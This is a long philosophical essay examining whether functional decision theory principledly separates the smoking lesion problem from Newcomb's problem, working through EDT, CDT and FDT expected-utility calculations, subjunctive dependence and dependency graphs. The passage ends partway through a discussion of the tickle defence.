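# Whether functional decision theory's line between lesion cases and predictor cases is principled

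## Two problems with the same structure and different answers

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. Two answers have long been standard. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should judge each act by how good she would expect the world to be given that she performs it. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should judge each act by its causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third answer, FDT, in *Functional Decision Theory*. It starts from the agent's decision function, which is the mathematical function her deliberation computes, taking beliefs, goals and observations as input and giving an act as output. According to FDT, she should choose as if she were setting that function's output everywhere the function is computed or represented.

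An FDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Much of FDT's appeal comes from this pair of verdicts, which neither causal nor evidential decision theory delivers in its standard form. Many decision theorists have held that the two cases are structurally the same problem. If they are, no consistent rule should answer them differently, so a defender of FDT has to say what the difference is.

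### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem to philosophers in 1969, naming it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if he predicted she would one-box, and has put nothing there otherwise. The predictor has since left. The dollars stand for utility, so nothing else about the outcome matters to the agent.

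| | Forecast: one box (B is full) | Forecast: two boxes (B is empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. Decision theorists call this dominance, meaning that one option is better whatever the state of the world. But dominance reasoning can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he should not study. He goes wrong because studying changes his chance of passing. Two-boxers hold that dominance reasoning avoids this flaw in Newcomb's problem, because the agent cannot change what the predictor did earlier.

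One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take two nearly always leave with a thousand. David Lewis replied for the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich* (1981) that they never had any choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." According to *Newcomb's problem*, an encyclopedia article on the puzzle, 39.0% of philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

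### The smoking lesion

The second problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms (1980), is set in an imaginary world where smoking does no harm. Smoking is still correlated with an invariably fatal lung cancer, but only because an arterial lesion causes both. The lesion makes people love smoking, and 99% of people with it develop the cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, even if she dies soon, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Should she smoke?

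Opinion on the smoking lesion is close to unanimous. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version with a gene in place of the lesion. He remarks that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are notoriously divided, but almost everyone thinks "refrain" is the wrong advice here. Refraining would deprive the agent of something she enjoys without improving her health. Philosophers therefore treat the smoking lesion as a fairly firm data point and argue from it to Newcomb's problem, and seldom argue in the other direction.

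### How the three theories evaluate an act

All three theories rank acts by expected utility, which is a weighted average. Take each outcome that an act might lead to, multiply its value by its probability, and add up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

Here a is the act, o runs over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the value of outcome o. The theories differ over what "supposing a" means.

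EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability P(o | a), which is how likely outcome o is given that the agent does a. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so box B is 99% likely to be full if we learn that she takes one box and 1% likely if we learn that she takes two.

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) does the same calculation and gets the same two figures. An EDT agent therefore takes one box, by a wide margin. If the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of agent, she would do so at any accuracy above 50.05%. The exception is an agent who is already certain that she will take two boxes. One-boxing then has probability zero for her, so she cannot condition on it and therefore cannot compare the options.

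Causal decision theorists think conditional probability is the wrong tool for evaluating acts, because it doesn't distinguish influence from evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the point with a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is some evidence that the second will too, but it has no effect on the second. In the same way, an act can be evidence of something good without helping to bring it about.

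CDT accordingly reads "supposing a" as an intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares use Judea Pearl's way of writing this down. Draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Set the act to a by hand, follow the arrows outwards from it, recalculate whatever they reach, and leave the rest alone. No arrow runs from the act to the contents of box B. Whatever probability p the agent gives to a full box, she must therefore use the same p for both options:

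One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

The second figure is larger by $1,000 for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. This calculation restates the dominance argument. She smokes for the same reason. No arrow runs from smoking to cancer, so her chance of cancer is the same on both suppositions, and smoking adds $1,000.

Like CDT, FDT evaluates choices by intervention, but an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function instead of on her act. Her diagram, the dependency graph, shows what changes when that output changes, and some of its arrows are not causal. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has an accurate model of how she reasons, so Yudkowsky and Soares draw one arrow from the function to her act and another from the function to the forecast. If she sets the output to "one box", the act changes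 and the probability that box B is full becomes 0.99. If she sets it to "two boxes", that probability becomes 0.01. The expected values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box. EDT gives the same figures, but an EDT agent reaches them by conditioning on her act as evidence, while the FDT agent follows the arrow from her decision function to the forecast.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different graph for the smoking lesion. An arrow still runs from the function to the act, but none runs from the function to the cancer. Changing the function's output doesn't change the probability of cancer, so smoking has the higher expected utility. They call the relation behind these arrows subjunctive dependence. A thing depends on a function in this way when the thing would be different if the function's output were different.

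### Turning one problem into the other

The case for treating the two problems alike goes back to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave CDT one of its first full statements in 1978. Yudkowsky and Soares credit them with the insight that a bit of renaming turns an EDT agent's model of Newcomb's problem into her model of the smoking lesion:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposed to take one box | No lesion |
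| Disposed to take two boxes | Lesion |
| Forecast of one box | No cancer |
| Forecast of two boxes | Cancer |
| Box B full | Alive |
| Box B empty | Dead |
| Takes one box | Refrains |
| Takes two boxes | Smokes |

The smoking lesion problem uses the same numbers as Newcomb's problem. In 1% of cases a person with the lesion avoids cancer or a person without it gets cancer, just as the predictor errs in 1% of cases. The pleasure of smoking, worth $1,000, replaces the sure $1,000 in box A. An EDT agent therefore values refraining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same values she gives one-boxing and two-boxing, so she refrains.

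In the model that Yudkowsky and Soares relabel, the act by assumption reveals the disposition perfectly, so everyone who smokes has the lesion and everyone who refrains lacks it. Their story gives no figure for how many people with the lesion smoke, but EDT recommends refraining even if the correlation is very weak. Suppose the probability of having the lesion is higher by d for an agent who smokes than for one who refrains. Smoking then raises the conditional probability of cancer by 0.98 × d, an expected loss of $980,000 × d against a gain of $1,000. EDT therefore recommends refraining once d exceeds roughly 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. EDT avoids this verdict only if the correlation vanishes almost entirely from the agent's point of view. The "tickle defence" of EDT is meant to show that it does, on the ground that an agent who knows her own desires learns nothing more about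 the lesion from her act.

A CDT agent can also use the same model for both problems and change only the labels. In each, a background factor that her physical act does not affect determines whether she gets the million. She then decides whether to take a sure thousand.

Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent can consistently either take one box and refrain from smoking, as EDT recommends, or take two boxes and smoke, as CDT recommends. Most people cannot believe that refraining is rational, so the argument counts heavily against one-boxing. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, James Joyce, a later defender of CDT, argues similarly that if it is silly to give up cigarettes to get rid of a lesion, it is also silly to try to fill a box after the predictor has gone, since the agent can do neither. The tickle defence does not support smoking while taking one box either, because, as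 Yudkowsky and Soares note, the version of EDT it yields recommends smoking and taking two boxes.

In his 1969 article, Nozick had already challenged anyone who wants to answer the two kinds of case differently to name a difference between them that matters to the decision. Yudkowsky quotes this challenge in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a paper that led up to FDT. He also quotes Gibbard and Harper's statement that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure" as their story of King Solomon, another case in which a hidden common cause links a tempting act to a bad outcome.

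FDT is a reply to that challenge. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the two problems share their payoffs, probabilities and causal arrows, but they argue that the problems differ in another respect. A predictor, unlike a lesion, models the agent and reasons about what she will do. On their view, the forecast therefore depends on the agent's decision function in a way that the cancer does not, and a graph that shows only causes omits this dependence. A CDT agent does not track such dependencies, so she can use the same graph for both problems, while an FDT agent needs two different graphs.

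The reply is logically consistent. The renaming shows that the problems are alike in every respect that EDT and CDT take into account, but it cannot show that they are alike in every respect that matters. Someone who already thinks a further relation matters therefore has no reason to accept Gibbard and Harper's two packages as the only ones.

But the reply depends heavily on a single arrow in the agent's graph. An FDT agent two-boxes if no arrow runs from her decision function to the forecast, and she may well refrain if one runs from the function to the cancer. FDT's formula does not determine where the arrows go, so the agent must already have the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding a general method for working out the graph is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

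It is also far from obvious at first why the arrow should appear in one case and not the other. The essay *Counterfactuals* puts the puzzle briefly. The lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, just as the state of the agent's brain in Newcomb's problem causes both the choice and the forecast. Why, then, is it reasonable to imagine the forecast changing along with the choice, but unreasonable to imagine the lesion changing along with the smoking?

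FDT's defenders are not the first to deny that lesion cases are Newcomb's problem under another name. According to *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987), an article in *Synthese*, stories about genetically influenced choices are equivalent not to the standard Newcomb problem but to a variant in which the predictor makes the forecast come true by interfering with the agent's decision. A gene that pushes someone towards smoking does resemble a predictor who interferes more than one who only forecasts. This distinction concerns what happens to the agent's choice, whereas FDT's concerns what the forecast depends on, and it comes with no recommendation to take one box. It does show that one can doubt the equivalence without first accepting FDT.

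### What would make the line principled

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT reaches its verdicts "in a principled and routinized manner" and without ad hoc adjustments for particular dilemmas. Nozick's Tanner Lectures help clarify what being principled requires by comparing two kinds of judge. One reaches whatever result seems best in the case at hand. The other finds a principle that fits most or all of the precedents and a range of hypothetical cases, then uses it to decide the present one. Only the second judge can discover that the principle goes against the result she was hoping for. This comparison suggests three requirements for a principled line between lesions and predictors.

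First, one must be able to state the criterion without mentioning the verdicts. Suppose someone proposed that a thing depends on the agent's decision function whenever treating it as dependent gives the right answer. That rule would yield one-boxing and smoking but explain neither. Functional decision theory invites this worry because it starts from a verdict. As Schwarz describes it, the driving intuition behind Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is that decision theorists have misjudged Newcomb's problem and others like it, and that the supposedly irrational choice is the rational one. Most theories in this field start from convictions about cases, and there is nothing wrong with that, but a person with no view about Newcomb's problem should be able to apply the resulting criterion.

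Second, the criterion has to settle new cases. "Predictors count and lesions do not" mentions no verdicts, but it is little more than a list with two entries. It doesn't settle how to classify a forecaster who never considers the agent's reasoning and simply looks up her genes. The forecaster is a predictor by occupation, but has much the same kind of evidence as a lesion would supply. A good criterion should classify such a case before anyone has decided what the agent ought to do in it, even when the answer is unwelcome.

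The third requirement is that the line depend on something that matters to choice. A criterion can meet the other two requirements and still fail this one. One example is the rule that a background process counts if it took place outside the agent's body. This rule mentions no verdicts, sorts nearly every imaginable case, and puts the predictor and the lesion on the sides where FDT needs them. But nobody would accept it, because nobody can say why location should affect what the agent has reason to do. Under this rule, the agent would have to change her answer if the predictor worked from a chip inside her skull, even with the same record and the same million at stake.

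## What it means for a prediction to depend on a decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce subjunctive dependence through the intuition that a forecast depends in some way on what the agent is going to do, while a lesion does not. Their later definition, which mentions neither predictors nor lesions, is that if two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function.

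A function here is a rule that pairs each input with one output. Addition pairs 6288 and 1048 with 7336, whether or not anyone does the sum. An agent's decision function is also such a rule, and a brain and a computer could both compute it, just as an abacus and a phone can both add. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what kind of thing a function is. They could have said that the two systems depend on each other, but they introduce the function as a third item only to simplify the exposition.

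### Twins, calculators and a scribe

The definition fits best in the case of the psychological twin. An agent and her twin reason in the same way from the same considerations, and both know it. They sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and must each cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent defects. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent treats her reasoning as going on in both rooms, so either both cooperate or both defect. She prefers the first, so she cooperates.

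David Lewis argued in 1979 that this problem is equivalent to Newcomb's, with the twin's cooperation in place of a prediction of one-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares extend the reasoning about the twin to the predictor. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent has, in effect, a twin of her in his mind. If she has reason to cooperate with a twin, they argue, she has the same reason to take one box.

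Yudkowsky and Soares use the calculators to argue that the link need not be causal. If one working calculator displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, another doing the same sum will almost certainly display 7336 too, even if it has a different design and is on the other side of the world. Because all calculators on Earth share a history, a common cause could explain the match, so they also imagine a calculator on the other side of the universe, built by aliens who discovered arithmetic for themselves. The two machines still agree. The possibility of error, such as a cosmic ray striking one of the calculators, weakens the inference from one display to the other without destroying it, and they take the same view of a predictor who is occasionally wrong.

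Their next example is a scribe in Paris who watches a calculator and writes down what it displays. What she writes depends on the display causally, and also subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the display had been different. Causal dependence is one kind of subjunctive dependence, so FDT keeps the causal dependencies in CDT and adds others.

But the scribe doesn't fit the definition, because she copies the display instead of adding the numbers. If a fault made the calculator display 7337, she would write 7337, whatever the correct sum was. Yudkowsky and Soares count her as dependent because she would have written something different if the display had been different. That test is looser than requiring her to compute the same function, and many more things pass it.

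The last example is a case of correlation without dependence. The calculator in Paris is pink, and so, by coincidence, is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. This is a weak analogy for the lesion, which causes both the love of smoking and the cancer. A closer one would be two calculators that are pink because one factory sprayed both from the same tank. If the Paris calculator had been green because the scribe chose another model, the Tokyo one would still be pink, but if it had been green because the tank held green paint, the Tokyo one would be green too. The looser test therefore gives no answer until someone decides what to hold fixed. The strict definition does give an answer, because a casing does not compute anything by being pink, so two machines can share a colour without depending on a common function. A cancer does not compute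 anything either, so it can be correlated with the love of smoking without any such dependence.

### One act or the function's output

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how FDT differs from CDT using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "banana" contains three tokens of a single type, the letter a. A printing error can spoil just one token, while a new typeface changes all three. A CDT agent imagines changing one token, her own act on this occasion, and works out the effects. An FDT agent imagines changing the type, which is what her decision function returns for this input, so every token changes too, including her twin's act and what a predictor concluded last week by simulating her.

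*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and its manuscript contains the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." FDT still ranks acts, although the slogan can sound like advice to find a better algorithm. The agent asks what would follow if her current reasoning came to a different conclusion. Since a function can return only what it does return, at least one of her suppositions is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is mathematically impossible.

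Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT's supposition is wrong. They argue that imagining the act changing while the function's output stays the same is like imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. Schwarz, in a passage that appears in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, replies that nobody has to imagine this, because a causal decision theorist who considers taking one box can consider a situation in which her decision function returns "one box".

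Schwarz's reply seems right, and it narrows the dispute to whether a forecast made last week varies with the act. Both sides can accept that the function's output does. The calculator example helps with the question about the forecast only if the predictor is relevantly like a second calculator.

### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares state the theory in one line, their equation (4):

FDT(P, G, x) := argmax over a in A of E( V | do( FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a ) )

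| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The agent's probabilities, which cover the outputs of mathematical functions as well as ordinary events |
| G | The dependency graph |
| x | What she has observed |
| A and a | The set of available acts, and one act from it |
| FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) | A variable in her model that stands for the output of her own decision function on these inputs |
| do( … = a ) | An intervention that sets that variable to a |
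| V | The value of the outcome |
| E | The expected value under that supposition |
| argmax | The act for which this expected value is highest |

The first "FDT" in the formula, on the left, is the act that the agent ends up choosing, while the underlined one on the right is a name inside her model. If x is 3, for instance, Zx̲ is the variable called Z3. She can reason about a variable named this way without already knowing its value, so the self-reference is harmless. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to construct a data structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

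CDT's formula has the same form, with do(ACT = a) in place of the intervention on the function. A CDT agent also updates her probabilities on what she observes, whereas an FDT agent uses her observations to choose which variable to set. In the standard Newcomb problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing, so x can be omitted.

For Newcomb's problem, the formula gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If we erase the arrow from the function to the forecast and change nothing else, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), FDT behaves just like CDT whenever the act is the only thing that depends on the agent's decision function. So if no arrow runs from the function to the cancer, an FDT agent smokes for the same reason a CDT agent does.

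An FDT agent can work out that agents like her take one box, so before she acts she may already be 99% sure that box B is full. People are often puzzled that she doesn't then take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that her actual confidence doesn't enter the comparison. She compares two suppositions, and under the supposition that her function returns "two boxes", the predictor probably foresaw this and left the box empty. The prediction changes with the supposition because her model has an arrow from her decision function to the prediction, not because she believes that a signal travels back to the predictor.

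### Where the graph comes from

Yudkowsky and Soares first wrote down a version of the theory that used an operator called "true" instead of a graph. The operator would take any logical or mathematical statement and give the agent's probabilities as they would be if the statement were true. The agent could then have asked how likely a full box would be if her function returned "one box". But it is unclear how to define such an operator. They observe that FDT doesn't need this operator if the agent already has a graph showing how changing a mathematical variable affects everything else, and they make that graph an input.

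Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT also takes a graph as given. The parallel is fair, but only partly. Pearl developed an account of how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, so two people who disagree about an arrow in a CDT agent's graph have some idea how to find out who is right. There is no such account for FDT's additional arrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that Pearl's framework can supply one.

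It is hard to see what experiment could test whether a prediction depends on a decision function, because nobody can make a function return a different output for the same input. A researcher could present the predictor with many agents who have different decision functions and check whether his forecasts differ accordingly. Success would show that he tracks something about the agents, but a predictor who only reads genes might also succeed if people with different genes tend to have different decision functions.

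Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists tend to use causal diagrams as heuristic devices and not as formal objects. In the structural equation models that Sjölander recommends, every variable has an equation, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first appears in the second's equation. A missing arrow expresses the assumption that it does not. FDT's graph for the smoking lesion therefore includes the assumption that the output of the agent's decision function does not appear in the equation for cancer. This assumption is very plausible, but the person drawing the graph has to supply it, and FDT's formula does not help check it.

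In a note to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares suggest that the agent can partly infer the arrows from her probabilities. She can't infer them fully, because a correlation between her act and the forecast is compatible with an arrow in either direction and also with a common cause. Gibbard and Harper's renaming makes the problem worse, because it gives an agent the same probabilities in Newcomb's problem as in the smoking lesion. To draw different graphs for the two cases, she needs further information.

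Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, doubts that a single method will work in every case and suggests developing graphs for particular applications. Artificial agents might learn from experience which graphs earn them the most utility. This could be good engineering, but it would not justify the line between lesions and predictors. Such an agent would draw an arrow because drawing it earns her more utility, but the arrow was supposed to explain why one-boxing earns more utility.

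### Three conditions under one name

Without a general method, an agent could still get by with a clear test for when to draw an arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares give three and move between them without comment. Their definition requires that two systems compute the same function. When they discuss Newcomb's predictor, they concede that he is "not literally implementing the same decision function" and ask only that he have an accurate representation of it, which might be a mental model, a computer simulation or some notes on scratch paper. When they explain why the cancer is different, they write that it "is not evaluating the agent's future decisions". These conditions come apart:

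| | Computes the function | Represents it accurately | Evaluates the future decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor who runs a perfect simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictor who reasons from accurate notes | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
| Psychological twin | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Forecaster who goes by eye colour | No | No | Yes |
| Lesion | No | No | No |

The choice of condition affects every case between the perfect simulation, which satisfies all three conditions, and the lesion, which satisfies none. A shift from one condition to another is easy to miss, probably because it makes no difference in those two cases, which matter most to FDT.

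The predictor with notes might use them to prove that the agent will take one box without himself going through her reasoning, just as one can tell that the product of two large even numbers is even without multiplying them. He represents her function but need not compute it, so the strict definition excludes him. Representing the function isn't enough to make a forecast depend on it, since a predictor could keep a perfect description of the agent in a drawer and make his forecast by tossing a coin. The third condition excludes the twin, who forecasts nothing, and admits anyone who forecasts the decision by any means.

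We could combine the first two conditions and say that a thing depends on a function if it computes the function or gets its result from an accurate representation of it. This sorts the table as FDT's defenders would want, but "accurate" is unclear when Newcomb's predictor is right only 99% of the time. As with the calculators, the predictor might run the right computation and occasionally make a mistake. But he might instead correctly compute a different, simpler function that gives the wrong answer for one agent in a hundred.

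Levinstein and Soares accept that FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms to deal with such predictors, and that no full theory of that similarity exists. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* goes further, concluding that FDT has no answer to Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. This follows from the strict definition, but not if an accurate representation is enough. In that case, the definition has to specify how accurate the representation must be.

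The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported Yudkowsky and Soares's work, closed the gap differently when it announced their paper. In MIRI's *New paper*, the FDT agent reasons that the predictor is "somehow computing the same decision function I am", which Yudkowsky and Soares had denied. The announcement also includes a blackmail problem. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and reliable predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving it, or there are termites and she will not pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying would be good news about the house. An FDT agent refuses, because her function's output affects whether the letter comes, but the termites "aren't predicting me, aren't computing my decision function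 at all."

The blackmail case is useful because it shows dependence within a single problem, where there is an arrow from the agent's decision function to the letter but none to the termites. However, the quoted phrase conflates two of the conditions, and the agent's argument for the arrow to the letter is bad. She infers from the reliability of the blackmailer's prediction that he must be computing her decision function, but a forecaster can be reliable by other means.

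Successive versions of *Cheating Death in Damascus* move away from this inference. In the paper, Death predicts which city the agent will be in and meets her there. In the workshop version, Soares and Levinstein (2017) have Death run "a copy or near copy" of her decision procedure, and they hold that Newcomb's predictor must run an algorithm that correlates very highly with the agent's. In the later manuscript, the copy is only a convenient stipulation, and Death may simply look the agent up in an appointment book. If he is reliable, they write, his decision depends on the output of her algorithm "regardless of the means he employs". The abstract of the published article (Levinstein and Soares) still describes the relation strictly, as one in which several implementations of a function give identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

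Reliability is a much weaker condition than the other three, and Levinstein and Soares do not apply it consistently. In one of their cases, 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. They say that the forecast does not depend on her algorithm and that she should take both boxes. Yet the predictor is right about 99% of blue-eyed people. If we call him unreliable because he would have forecast two boxes for her whatever she decided, we are using "reliable" to mean that the forecast would have changed with her decision, which is the relation we wanted to explain.

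The example also fails to separate FDT from EDT. An agent who knows that her eyes are blue already knows what the predictor forecast. Her act gives her no further evidence about it, so an EDT agent would take both boxes too. To separate the two theories, the predictor would have to use a trait that the agent cannot observe in herself.

The post *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* proposes a different test. According to one reader's summary, a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it rests on correlations that survive a free choice of her source code. If someone rewrote her code, a predictor who reads it would change his forecast, but her eyes would stay blue. This test requires no impossible supposition, and it also classifies the lesion correctly, since a new program would not remove it. But it replaces the original question of what would happen if this function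 had a different output with the somewhat different question of what would happen if the agent ran a different program.

Levinstein and Soares also accept a kind of dependence that does not involve prediction. In a problem devised by Andy Egan, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she doesn't want to die. On the reading they find most natural, being a psychopath consists in how one would act in various circumstances. The agent's decision function settles how she would act, so it also settles whether she is a psychopath, even if she was born one way or the other. An FDT agent therefore draws an arrow from the function to the trait and does not press the button. The trait depends on the function because the function's outputs are part of what the trait is, not because the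 trait computes, represents or forecasts anything. An arterial lesion is different because it may lead people to smoke but does not consist in a disposition to smoke.

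## How a lesion that works through desires enters the calculation

Because the lesion makes people love smoking, it changes the goals that an agent's decision function takes as input. A graph with a single arrow from the function to the act leaves out this effect. Yudkowsky and Soares include it when they work through the problem formally, and their calculation shows which part of the graph produces the verdict.

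### Two utility functions

The agent has one of two utility functions. If she has the lesion, she values smoking at $1,000, and if she doesn't, she values it at −$1. The two functions are otherwise identical, and both assign $1,000,000 to avoiding cancer. She uses her utility function whenever she weighs her options, but she cannot inspect it to tell which of the two it is.

With two possible utility functions, there are also two decision functions that she might be running. Call the output of the first one s and the output of the second one r. The lesion determines which of them controls what she does:

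With the lesion: act = s

Without the lesion: act = r

Suppose that she does in fact have the lesion, so that her deliberation settles s. Let p be the probability she gives to having the lesion, and q the probability she gives to r being "smoke". Someone with the lesion has a 1% chance of avoiding cancer, which is worth $10,000 on average. Someone without it has a 99% chance, worth $990,000. She compares two suppositions:

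If s is "smoke": p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

If s is "refrain": p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

No arrow runs from s to the lesion, so she uses the same p on both lines. The terms for not having the lesion are also the same, because in that case r controls her act and s makes no difference. The two lines therefore differ by p × $1,000 in favour of smoking. If p is 0.2 and q is 0, the expected value of smoking is $794,200 and that of refraining is $794,000, so she smokes.

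The right value for q is zero. An agent without the lesion does the same calculation with the other utility function, finds that smoking would cost her (1 − p) × $1, or 80 cents, and refrains.

A CDT agent who loves smoking and has the same beliefs also smokes, but she calculates a larger gain. She intervenes on the act itself, so she imagines herself smoking whether or not she has the lesion, and she compares $795,000 with $794,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* uses a graph with the same effect for a similar case with a gene. The FDT agent erases every arrow into the act except the one from her decision function, so the gene no longer influences whether she smokes. The two FDT graphs differ in how the gene or lesion reaches the act, but in both, nothing runs from the decision function back to the gene or lesion.

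### What the missing arrow does

In a population of such FDT agents, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. If we learn that one of them smokes, we can be certain that she has the lesion. Conditioning on the act therefore gives very different figures:

Smoking: $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Refraining: $990,000

An EDT agent who believed this about her own acts would refrain. The FDT agent accepts the same facts about smokers and still smokes, because she leaves the probability of the lesion at 0.2 when she supposes that s is different. If we drew an arrow from s to the lesion, so that she had the lesion exactly when s was "smoke", equation (4) would also give $11,000 and $990,000, and she would refrain. Even a very weak dependence of the lesion on s would be enough, just as a very weak correlation is enough for EDT. If setting s to "smoke" raised the probability of the lesion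 from 0.2 to 0.2003, refraining would have the higher expected payoff.

Leaving the arrow out does give the right answer to one factual question, which is how smoking affects the average payoff. Suppose that a fifth of a large population has the lesion. If everyone with it smokes and everyone else refrains, the average payoff is $794,200. If everyone refrains, it is $794,000. The FDT agent calculates the same two figures. The figures from conditioning compare people who have the lesion with people who don't, and a smoker cannot move from one group to the other by giving up smoking. However, *Did EDT get it right all along?* (2017) defends the evidential answer in medical cases of this kind, so agreement about them is not quite complete.

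The comparison of averages assumes that a fifth of the population would have the lesion whatever s was. That is plausible for an arterial lesion, but it is the same assumption that the missing arrow represents, applied to a population instead of one agent, so the comparison can't justify it.

### The same structure with an arrow

Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem has almost the same structure as the formal lesion model. Both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees their contents before choosing. The predictor has put the million in box B if and only if he predicted that she would take only that box on seeing it full.

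If she sees a full box, CDT and EDT both tell her to take both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent takes one. Let f be the output of her decision function when box B is full and e its output when box B is empty. The prediction determines what she sees, so it determines whether f or e controls her act, just as the lesion determines whether s or r does. But Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from f to the prediction. If e is "two boxes" and the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figures are:

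If f is "one box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

If f is "two boxes": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If we remove the arrow from f to the prediction and let g be the probability of a full box, taking both boxes is better by g × $1,000. This has the same form as the p × $1,000 advantage of smoking.

| | Smoking lesion | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|
| What determines which function controls the act | The lesion | The prediction |
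| The possible outputs | s if she loves smoking, r if she doesn't | f if box B is full, e if it is empty |
| Arrow back from the function | None | From f to the prediction |
| Gain from the tempting act if there is no such arrow | p × $1,000 | g × $1,000 |
| FDT's verdict | Smoke | Take one box |

Neither timing nor strength of correlation can explain why only one graph has the arrow. The lesion and the prediction are both in place before the agent chooses, and in a population of FDT agents the lesion matches the act perfectly, while the predictor makes mistakes. Influence on which function controls the act cannot explain it either, because both the lesion and the prediction have that influence.

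Yudkowsky and Soares state, without giving a reason, that whether the cancer develops does not depend on the output of the FDT procedure. There is a reason in how the two stories work. The predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing a full box, which is f, and fills the box accordingly. An explanation of the prediction therefore has to mention f, while an explanation of how the agent came to have a lesion doesn't have to mention s or r.

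Suppose two clerks each have to key one of two sums into a calculator. The first tosses a coin to decide which. The second looks up both answers and keys in the sum with the larger one. We can tell from the display which sum either clerk chose, but if one of the sums had a different answer, only the second clerk might have chosen differently. Like the coin toss, the lesion determines which calculation takes place, but the results of the calculations played no part in causing it.

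This is a good reason for leaving the arrow out, and it doesn't depend on a view about whether to smoke. But it requires more information than the agent's probabilities and the order of events. The arrow would be justified if people's choices affected who had the lesion, and some stories come close to this. In Yudkowsky's earlier version of the problem, people with a certain gene are prone to fatal throat abscesses, and natural selection has given them a tendency to chew gum because chewing protects against the abscesses. Yudkowsky adds in a note that the gene persists either because it is a common mutation or because it has other benefits, so its presence does not depend on chewing. Without that note, one might suspect that the gene is common because of what its carriers choose to do.

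### The tickle defence

An EDT agent refrains only because her act would be evidence of something she doesn't already know. Ellery Eells, a philosopher who defended EDT, argued that a self-aware agent would not learn anything new from her act. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, an agent who feels the desire (the "tickle") can infer that she has the lesion before she decides. In the formal model, she would then assign the lesion a probability of 1 whether she supposes that she smokes or that she refrains. Smoking would be worth $11,000 and refraining $10,000, so under EDT she should smoke.

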